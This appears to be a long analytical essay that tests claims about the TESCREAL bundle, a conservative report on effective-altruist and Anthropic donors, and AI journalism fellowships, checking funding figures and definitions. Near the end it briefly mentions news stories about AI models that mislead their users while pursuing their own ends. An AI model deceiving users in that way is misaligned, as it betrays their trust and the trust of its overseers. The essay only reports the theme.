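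*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the case for treating the seven as one bundle. The first argument is that all seven have close links to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. The second is that their communities overlap today. Their members expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, and Gebru and Torres find the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes among them, along with a preoccupation with IQ. The third is that the same rich men provide much of the funding. Jaiswal's list of them includes Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

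Gebru and Torres drew on writings by the leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded what, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources show what the leaders wrote and whom they knew, but much less about what their followers believe. Bostrom's papers, for example, don't show how many AI researchers agree with him. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, but argue that the ideologies still drive the race to build it because the people who hold them set the goals and supply the money.

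### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres had already explained the acronym in 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The article defines "TESCREAList" twice, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and then as anyone "linked to more than one" of its seven ideologies.

Seven beliefs can be combined in 128 ways, including holding none of them. If "most" means at least four, the first definition covers 64 of those combinations and the second covers 120. Being linked to an idea is also much weaker than endorsing it.

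The second definition is even easier to meet because the ideologies overlap. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variants of transhumanism, so anyone who holds one of those three holds at least two of the ideologies. So does an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and thinks we owe a great deal to future generations, even if they don't want to live forever, upload a brain or build AGI.

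Torres has said in an FAQ that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists, and denies ever claiming that everyone in one of the acronym's movements does. Both definitions are consistent with that. But a malaria donor with longtermist sympathies counts under only one of them, and effective altruism has many such people.

### The rings and the money lines

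Globaia draws each ideology as a ring. Readers can select a person to see which rings that person belongs to and where their money went. The accompanying text describes the bundle as "largely the same people wearing different hats".

Globaia's own lists don't support this. Their 26 entries cover 18 people, 13 of whom appear under only one ideology. Bostrom appears under four, Yudkowsky under three, and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. Without Bostrom, nobody on the lists would connect effective altruism or longtermism to the other five ideologies. Goertzel is the only person listed under cosmism, and he appears under no other ideology.

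These are short selections, and fuller lists would show more overlap. For example, Goertzel took part in Extropian circles, and Tallinn, whom Globaia lists only under Rationalism, co-founded two of the organisations it lists under longtermism. The overlap among leading figures is real, but it depends heavily on a handful of unusually well-connected people, so it does not by itself show that the seven communities are one.

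The diagram's eight funding lines require more careful reading. One, labelled $5.16 million, runs from Open Philanthropy to Musk's AI company, xAI. According to the caption, Open Philanthropy gave the money to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. The centre received that grant in late 2022, before Musk founded xAI in 2023.

Another line shows Musk pledging $1 billion to OpenAI, though its caption says that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged that sum together. A pledge is also not a payment. These mistakes are Globaia's, and readers can catch them by reading the captions, but anyone who looks only at the lines will be misled.

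### The claims that records can settle

Many of the factual claims hold up. In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Torres said that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and another transhumanist, Anders Sandberg, made contact through the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom's presence on the list is hard to dispute, because Torres found a message he had sent to it claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for the racial slur in the message but, by Torres's account, did not take back the claim itself.

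The early funding of AI companies is probably the critique's strongest evidence. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010 with money from Thiel, Tallinn and Musk. They approached Thiel at his mansion after the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. AGI was an unfashionable goal at the time and few ordinary investors would have funded it, so this money may have changed what happened.

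Anthropic's early investors fit the pattern too. Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million (71%) of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first rounds, so "most of it" came from people on the map even without counting Tallinn and Moskovitz. It is harder to say whether Bankman-Fried invested because he believed in the ideas or because he hoped to make money.

But the believers' share of the money shrank once AI began to sell. By 2023 Microsoft was reportedly investing $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times what the founders had together pledged. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but argues that profit is only part of the explanation. That argument is fair for 2010 but weaker as an explanation for the size of the race now.

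According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres write that the billionaires on their list have contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to the bundle. That figure looks doubtful. Moskovitz and Tuna had given away a little over $4 billion by late 2025, across all causes, including malaria. Adding Buterin's $665 million gift, the whole OpenAI pledge, the $500 million for Anthropic and the FTX Future Fund's $160 million brings the total to about $6.3 billion. The total would reach tens of billions only if it included other business investments by people like Musk and Andreessen, or fortunes that donors had promised but not yet given.

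An older version of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from Gebru's research institute, links to Politico's report on the Future of Life Institute under the heading "The Future of Life's $665 million TESCREAL donation". The heading labels Buterin's gift but omits that the Future of Life Institute disclaims two of the seven ideologies and has spent little of the money.

### Does ancestry shape present aims?

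The link from eugenics to transhumanism runs mainly through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. A note behind Globaia's diagram says he developed the idea while he was president, but the essay came two years before his presidency. The error hardly matters, because Huxley had been active in the society for decades.

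The main question is whether anything in today's AI policy comes from him, and no membership list can answer it. A shared intellectual ancestor explains a present aim only if someone passed the aim down and people without that ancestor are less likely to have it.

Effective altruism fails the first part of this test because it began separately from the Rationalist community. In the same year that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can to fight global poverty. Their main inspiration was the philosopher Peter Singer, who had argued since 1972 that the rich must help distant strangers. Torres, however, describes effective altruism as roughly what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics. The two communities did grow close later, and a large part of effective altruism took up the Rationalists' worry about AI, but that doesn't mean its work on global poverty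 descends from eugenics.

The ancestry argument would also count against statistics, which Gebru's own field depends on. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", was a founder of modern statistics, and DAIR's reading list includes an article by Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped the subject. But calculating a correlation doesn't commit anyone to Galton's views on breeding, and Gebru presumably agrees.

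*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of religion and apocalypse to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century, especially about Christian postmillennialism, the belief that a golden age will precede Christ's return. Even if that genealogy is accurate, it doesn't show whether Gebru and Torres are right about AI.

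The writings and actions of leading figures in recent decades give Gebru and Torres better evidence than the ancestry of the ideas does. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. He also thought other developments would make this irrelevant long before evolution could have much effect, so it was never one of his main concerns. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people that subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added points only above 120. The system also favoured people working on AI over those working on poverty.

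A movement whose leaders try out something like that has a problem, whatever its intellectual origins. The evidence is strongest against the people who wrote these things or designed the score. It is weaker against the thousands of others included in the charge, and very weak against the policy work. For example, RAND's Jeff Alstott asked senators to make AI developers guard their models against theft, a request that had nothing to do with who has children.

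*Against TESCREALISM*, from the newsletter of Matthew Adelstein, the student who answered David Sacks, objects to a similar claim of guilt through funding. Torres had criticised Luke Muehlhauser, later of Open Philanthropy, partly because he once worked for an organisation that Thiel funded. Adelstein replies that, by this reasoning, a donation from Thiel to the Red Cross would taint everyone who works there. This is a good answer to that claim, but it doesn't address the better point that Thiel's $1.6 million helped Yudkowsky's institute exist at all.

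### Brennan's reply

The fullest reply was Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that grew out of the effective-altruist community. Brennan, who belongs to the circles being criticized, begins by conceding that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions most people would find odd, even though they disagree about almost everything in AI policy. Both think that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars.

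Brennan compares this with American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share. The term TESCREAL can help outsiders in the same way. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

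Brennan and Torres also disagree about how longtermists weigh tiny probabilities. Torres quotes a calculation in which Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. (His numbers actually give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times his stated result.) If people acted on such calculations, they could justify nearly any sacrifice today, which alarms Torres.

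Brennan answers that hardly anyone does. Philosophers treat such results as paradoxes to avoid, and people who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous systems within decades. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. On this view, Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about a factual question, how dangerous AI is. That seems right for most of the policy debate, but not all of it. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky gave weight to future people as well as the living, replying that enough should survive to rebuild the population and still have a chance of reaching the stars.

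The rest of Brennan's article is less useful as a defence. Brennan attacks Torres for having called for a halt to technological innovation and economic growth, and points out the harm this would do to premature babies who need incubators. The criticism may well be fair, but Torres's map could be accurate even if Torres's plans for society are bad. Brennan also does not address the charge of eugenics, and mostly sets Gebru aside because Torres has written more.

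### The charge of conspiracy thinking

Other critics have attacked the framework from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, did so in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode with both of them, contrasts their futurism with a "bourgeois" kind. Hughes has a personal stake, since he is a transhumanist and founded his institute with Bostrom. He is also a decent counterexample to the bundle, because his transhumanism is left-wing and he has little in common with Thiel.

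The charge that the TESCREAL critique is a conspiracy theory is too strong if taken literally. A conspiracy theorist claims that a group is secretly carrying out a plan. Gebru and Torres group people under an unflattering name, but they mostly quote published books, and their argument doesn't depend on those people having agreed on anything.

Still, some of the language invites the comparison. Torres wrote in 2023 that these ideologies had "infiltrated the highest echelons of power", although their adherents had been promoting them in bestsellers and at public conferences. A more serious weakness in the reasoning is that if warning against AGI and rushing to build it both confirm the theory, it's hard to think of anything a technology billionaire could do that would count against it. Musk did both in 2023, signing the letter that called for a pause and founding xAI about three months later.

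### Accelerationists and advocates of a pause

The disagreement over how fast to develop AI is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a single TESCREAL bundle. Torres puts accelerationists such as Andreessen in the same group as Yudkowsky, though they want nearly opposite laws. Accelerationists want little or no regulation and think delay will lead to deaths. Yudkowsky wants an international ban, with military strikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

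Torres has always acknowledged this and answers it consistently. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists, the most organised advocates of faster AI development, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres compared the quarrel to a family feud, vicious but "among family members who share most everything else". Both sides expect superhuman machines and want humanity's descendants to fill the universe. They disagree about whether AGI built now would get them there or kill them first. For a while, Andreessen described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList".

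This answer works well for Andreessen and Yudkowsky, and Brennan grants most of it. It works less well for the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in 2026. The Pentagon attacked the movement in the name of "Americanism", and people can want to beat China without having any opinion about uploaded minds. On the other side, most of the 63% of Americans who see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity have probably never heard of cosmism. Both camps have many allies from outside the TESCREAL family, so a dispute inside one worldview can't explain the whole fight.

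The family resemblance also doesn't help anyone predict votes, or who will lobby and on which side. People on the TESCREAL map took opposing sides on SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models. Musk supported it, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had worked on it with its author. Altman's OpenAI opposed it, and Andreessen's venture capital firm campaigned against it.

Torres coined the TESCREAL label and entirely rejects the worldview it describes. But according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, as do some believers in that worldview. On the biggest question in AI policy, Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

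The label is more useful for predicting what people will treat as important. Someone who holds several of the ideologies in the acronym is likely to think that AGI is possible, fairly near, and more important than biased software. That is relevant to Deborah Raji's 2023 complaint that a fixation on extinction would crowd out present harms. The label can also help explain why founders who warn that AGI could cause extinction build it anyway. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper that uses the framework to argue that the promised utopia leaves out Black people, also argues that the threat of apocalypse drives people with these beliefs to develop AGI first. This fits Musk and Altman, who have both warned about AGI and raced to build it, but not most of the pause movement, whose members want to stop everyone, themselves included, from building it.

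### Criticism that does without the bundle

Much of Gebru and Torres's argument about AI doesn't depend on Huxley or the history of transhumanism. They argue that nobody can properly test a system built to do anything, because engineers need to know what a product is for before they can design a safety test. In 2022 Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve maths problems and more, then withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce false text that sounded authoritative. Developers do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, but these tests can't cover every possible use.

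The complaint that AI companies use talk of safety to draw attention away from their own conduct also doesn't depend on assigning anyone to an ideology. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. Critics can compare that with the company's statements about benefiting humanity. Kayser-Bril, who likens AI companies to cigarette makers, similarly explains their talk of extinction by what they gain from it. Readers can check his explanation against which rules the companies support and which they fight.

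*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offers a way to keep some of the criticism of ideas without lumping different views together. It separates the general concept of AI safety, which nearly everyone can accept, from particular conceptions of it. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception, in which AGI has a special and desirable place in human history. Someone who rejects that conception entirely can still want companies to test their models, and someone who fully accepts it may have a sound proposal for how to test them.

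## The Bull Moose Project's "$43 Billion Machine"

Two years after Gebru and Torres grouped effective altruists with Silicon Valley's accelerationists because of their beliefs, the conservative Bull Moose Project tied effective altruists to the Democratic Party because of their money. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, came out in late April 2026 and describes a "small network" of effective-altruist megadonors and the people behind Anthropic. In the executive summary, Bull Moose claimed that this "donor class" had already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It put the donors' political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

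The partisan claim is probably close to the truth for Anthropic's leaders and employees. The $43 billion figure is much less well supported, because about 86% of it was an estimate of what unsold shares might be worth, and most of the largest donor's past grants had nothing to do with AI. The press release also made claims that went well beyond those in the executive summary.

### The publisher and the New York Post

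Bull Moose is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit led by Aiden Buzzetti, according to Wikipedia's *Bull Moose Project*. Such groups can campaign on policy without naming their donors, so outsiders don't know who funds it. The technology blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, from Pixel Envy, points out that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million.

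Pixel Envy also places Bull Moose on OpenAI's side of a proxy war with Anthropic over who writes AI policy, but the evidence for this is thin. The Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) lists attacks on index funds and support for immigration enforcement, a Texas law on app stores, and an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms. A front for the technology industry would be unlikely to support the last two. A simpler explanation is that Bull Moose supports the Trump administration, which was in open conflict with Anthropic that spring. The administration had barred federal agencies from using the company's products and designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

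The same week, Lydia Moynihan cited the figures in the New York Post as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune". Her article was about hidden money, but it quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs a group called Build American AI, without telling readers who funds the group. Build American AI is connected to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

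### Where the $37.8 billion came from

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes in the company. They never named a sum, so it is misleading to write that anyone "publicly committed" $37.8 billion.

The figure had appeared a few weeks earlier in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer, an AI news site, started from a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of Anthropic, which investors then valued at $380 billion. That makes $6.84 billion per founder, and 80% of it is $5.47 billion. Transformer rounded this down to $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven to get $37.8 billion. Without the rounding, the answer would be $38.3 billion. Bull Moose therefore probably took its number from Transformer, or from someone who had copied it. (Transformer's main funder, as it happens, is Coefficient Giving.)

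Transformer had attached two conditions, that the Forbes estimate was right and that Anthropic would go public at the same valuation. Bull Moose's summary omitted both, and the second turned out to be badly wrong. Fortune (2026) had reported in January that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that by October the same pledge was worth about $79 billion at the latest private share price. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each.

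| When in 2026 | How the founders' stakes were valued | Value of the 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January | $3.7 billion per founder | $20.7 billion |
| March | 1.8% each of a $380 billion company | $37.8 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | $79.4 billion |
| November | $83 a share | $112 billion |

By this method, Bull Moose's "machine" would have been worth about $27 billion in January and $118 billion in November, even if nobody had donated any more money in between. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.4 billion.

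The pledge is also a weak commitment. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges have no legal force, and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

That timing matters because Bull Moose warned of a threat to "Republican electoral prospects in 2026". The midterm elections took place on 3 November, about two weeks before the shares began trading. Current and former employees could sell stock in February, but only up to $6 billion in total.

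The founders promised the money to "philanthropic causes", and American charities cannot legally support candidates. A founder could still give through an organisation that funds politics, so Bull Moose's fear isn't absurd, but it had no evidence that any of them planned to. One early gift will be hard to describe as left-wing. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the children's savings programme named after the president.

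Bull Moose also left out what is now a large part of the promised money. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, according to an estimate Canelakes cites, and Anthropic's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. The company has separately put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

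### What the $5.9 billion paid for

Money already spent is better evidence than a pledge of what donors want. Bull Moose attributed $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion to Coefficient Giving, which is believable because the funder's own total was slightly higher.

Coefficient's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of this went to AI. Its AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone are 13% of the $3.9 billion. Adding the $351 million it committed in 2025 to Weiss-Blatt's broad count of about $780 million up to the end of 2024 gives an upper limit of about $1.13 billion, or 29%.

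So at least 70% of the largest item in the $5.9 billion probably went to causes other than AI, mainly global health but also farm animal welfare and scientific research. Some conservatives may object to animal welfare campaigns, but it is harder to call malaria bed nets a left-of-centre cause, because the US government's malaria programme began under George W. Bush.

The balance has since shifted. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI. Commitments differ from payments, but AI may still receive around half of this year's money. In July, however, Coefficient also raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

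The executive summary doesn't break down the other $2 billion. If it includes the $611 million in political giving, then political giving is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, and about $1.4 billion remains, presumably from the other donors Bull Moose names: Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Sam Bankman-Fried.

### Three versions of the same numbers

Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the press release, changed what several of the figures measure. Moynihan changed some of them again.

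| Figure | Executive summary | Press release | New York Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Deployed by the donor class | Rounded to $6 billion, spent by groups "backed by Anthropic" on Democrats and left-wing causes | Spent by donors around Coefficient Giving |
| $37.8 billion | Publicly committed by the donor class | Rounded to $40 billion, pledged by Anthropic's founders to "manipulate American public opinion" | Publicly pledged by the same donors |
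| $611 million | Political giving | Absent | Gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations |
| 99.8% | Share of the political giving that went to Democrats | Share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees that went to Democrats | Share of the candidates who were Democrats |

The first row contains the worst distortion. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, but his grants come mostly from a Facebook fortune that predates the company. A reader of the press release would instead think that Anthropic had funded $6 billion of spending for one party. Buzzetti described the whole sum as support for Democrats and left-wing causes, although it includes spending on malaria and Bull Moose itself counted only $611 million as political giving.

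Buzzetti also claimed that these organisations had blocked the hiring of Republicans. If the fellowships that Bull Moose complains about are an example, the evidence suggests the opposite, because in 2025 more Horizon fellows worked in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones.

The 99.8% figure means something different in each of the three texts. It could be true in all of them only by an odd coincidence, because Anthropic's people gave a small part of the $611 million and a share of candidates isn't a share of dollars.

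The 99.8% figure is almost certainly wrong as a share of the $611 million, because it would leave only about $1.2 million for everyone other than Democrats. Bull Moose includes Bankman-Fried in its donor class, and his political committee spent $28 million in 2022, all of it in Democratic primaries. But Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million to Republicans in the same election cycle, and later pleaded guilty to a scheme in which money from Bankman-Fried's companies paid for such donations. Bull Moose must have left out the Republican side of FTX's giving or calculated the percentage from something other than the $611 million.

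Even if the total were corrected for Salame, Republicans would have received only a few percent of it. Moskovitz alone gave $135 million, all of it to Democrats by Bull Moose's count, and Hoffman and Hastings were large Democratic donors long before anyone linked them to AI safety.

### How Anthropic and its staff give

The press release's version, about Anthropic's founders, board and employees, is much more plausible. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that Dario Amodei endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post, and had given more than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given about $401,000 to four campaigns that Transformer tracked, all of them Democratic.

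The Examiner's headline figure of $174 million includes donations from board members and investors as well as Amodei's $214,000, which is about 0.1% of the total. Investors may buy shares because they expect a profit, so their donations don't show what the company or its founders want.

Anthropic's own election money is less partisan. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By November, Anthropic's total for the year had reached $40 million. Public First planned from the start to back candidates from both parties through two super PACs. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) reported that the rival Leading the Future had already raised more than $125 million when Anthropic made its first gift.

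The February gift came two months before Bull Moose's report and is many times what Transformer found employees giving to candidates. The press release's 99.8% figure excludes it because Buzzetti counted only donations from founders, board members and employees. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported that Amodei later gave Public First $1 million himself and that five other employees gave more than $2 million between them. Those gifts are hard to count toward either party's percentage, although a full account would need to show how much each of the group's two arms spent.

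The best-known race Public First spent money on was a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. In February, the group's Democratic arm put $450,000 behind Alex Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and it went on to spend millions. An anti-regulation super PAC also spent millions to defeat Bores, which helped Micah Lasher win the nomination. A tally by party would count the spending by Anthropic's side as help for Democrats, even though it did not help a Democrat beat a Republican.

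AI policy explains this spending better than party does. Mission Local found in federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 that Amodei and his staff backed the same pro-Bores and pro-regulation committees, while OpenAI's employees gave to causes their bosses opposed. Employees of both companies gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Still, Anthropic's staff could have found Republicans who favour AI rules, but their direct gifts to candidates went overwhelmingly to Democrats, so they probably cared about party as well as policy.

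Bull Moose says the network is copying SB 53, California's AI safety law, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans govern all five states, so such a bill can pass there only with Republican votes, which also fits badly with the idea of a plot against Republicans.

### One donor class?

Bull Moose treats Anthropic, its staff, its investors, Moskovitz and effective altruism as a single class of donors. These groups do overlap a lot at the top. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, according to Longterm Wiki, and his co-founder Jack Clark has signed it too. The chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism has served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective-altruism conference in San Francisco in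 February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

These ties make it hard to accept that the company has little to do with the movement, even though the Amodeis choose not to call themselves effective altruists. It is reasonable to expect the movement's ideas to affect where much of the founders' money goes.

But the founders' ties are weak evidence about the company's 5,300 employees. The 60-odd current and former staff known to have signed the 10% pledge would make up only about 1% of the present workforce even if they all still worked there. The true number could be several times higher, because not everyone makes a pledge public. But about half the staff take part in Anthropic's share donation programme, so most of the people giving away stock have no known connection to the pledge. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s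 IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, avoids this difficulty by sorting the newly rich employees into open effective altruists, secret ones and the "EA-curious". Almost anyone who gives to charity could count as "EA-curious", and no employee can prove that they aren't secretly an effective altruist.

Including investors makes the class even broader. Anthropic's largest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and few people would call those companies part of an effective-altruist network. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, fits Bull Moose's definition, yet his grant rounds for 2024 and 2025 awarded about $1.3 million to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. That sum is tiny compared with $5.9 billion, but it shows that at least one of these donors funds conservative work on technology policy, which Buzzetti's description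 of the spending excludes.

Members of the supposed class also disagree about Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Even if she is wrong about the reason, she is a prominent campaigner against AI development who regards both Coefficient and Anthropic as opponents, so a map that shows all three as allies would mislead its readers.

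### A more careful account of the same money

An August article in Pirate Wires (2026) about the coming donations is hardly friendly to effective altruism but makes its assumptions clear. It covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, and estimates that "well over $100 billion" could become available for philanthropy if both companies sold shares above their latest valuations. When Anthropic listed in November, the founders' pledge alone passed that level on paper.

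Pirate Wires also makes a more limited claim. It predicts that the new millionaires will "likely" turn to a few grantmakers with ties to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and that this will make those organisations very powerful. That would concentrate decisions among a few people without any secret plan. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has said he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He has an obvious reason to play down his power, but Anthropic's employees can give to any charity they like, and the founders haven't named recipients.

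Pirate Wires is less careful in *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), an opinion piece from two weeks earlier, which describes Anthropic as a company "founded on EA principles" and predicts that effective altruism's institutions will handle the billions. However, the piece gives a more useful figure for current spending than Bull Moose does. It reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025. That figure covers a single year and a specific type of funder, and it doesn't include a forecast of share prices.

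Total wealth is also different from the amount given each year. Analysts cited by Gizmodo expected Anthropic's listing to add about $15 billion a year to American giving, an increase of 2.5%. That would be twelve times what the six grantmakers gave in 2025, so even a modest share of it could transform a field as small as AI safety.

Transformer found a more serious problem with this money than its politics. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews of the company's claims about its models, but the nonprofits best placed to do them may soon depend on donations from its employees. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version, acknowledged that staff "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. The evaluator METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and says it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI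 accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, which Bull Moose lists as a front group, had no published policy on donations from such companies' employees when Transformer checked in March.

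## Reports that fellowships and grants steer news coverage

The donors who fund outside safety evaluators also fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit started in 2022 that pays reporters to cover AI in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, NBC News and Time. In 2025 and 2026, several articles presented the center as proof of a claim close to Weiss-Blatt's, that donors had paid for the media's fear of AI. The articles were right about where the money came from, and at least one newsroom failed to disclose it. But their two most striking numbers, 80 "embedded" journalists and $7,600 a story, are unexplained and probably misleading. Nobody seems to have tested whether the funded reporters cover AI differently from their colleagues.

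### Who pays the fellows and who picks them

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes a one-year programme of three months' training followed by nine months of reporting in a newsroom. Some fellows stay for a second year. Tarbell pays fellows $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, so the host newsroom gets a full-time reporter without paying a salary. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before newsrooms interview them, so editors have a say only over candidates Tarbell has already approved.

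Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in grants to the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of it, Jaan Tallinn 8%, and the Future of Life Institute 0.6% ($150,000). Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several other donors, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, so the database is incomplete. Still, Tarbell would be in serious financial trouble if Coefficient withdrew.

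Tarbell's rules are meant to stop that dependence from affecting coverage. Donors have no control over what fellows write, and fellows answer to the editors at their host newsrooms. Tarbell names anyone who gives more than $10,000. It also asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support but doesn't require them to.

Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That may well be true, but where it advertises affects who applies. A call for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It also said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which an editor might consider a poor reason to become a reporter.

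### What the Examiner found in the fellows' stories

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by that year's fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists who work on AI safety.

The Examiner's own list of those angles is weak evidence that donors were paying for stories about extinction. It includes chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. Most of these are present-day harms that Deborah Raji and other critics accused effective altruists of ignoring. Only one item, AI models that mislead their users while pursuing their own ends, is a typical worry of people who fear losing control of AI.

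The Washington Examiner conceded that some fellows' headlines contained positive news about AI. In October 2025, the fellow at the South China Morning Post wrote about a Chinese technology firm that said AI had made its research more efficient. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study of how flattering chatbots might harm mental health. The Examiner discounted the good news because the same reporters often wrote negative pieces, and because studies show that negative headlines attract more readers. The second reason weakens its case, because it gives editors a motive to run bad news regardless of who pays the reporter.

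The Examiner also pointed to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and then published articles critical of AI companies. The Examiner itself reported that the grant was for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. A donor who wanted to turn readers against a new technology would be unlikely to choose those themes.

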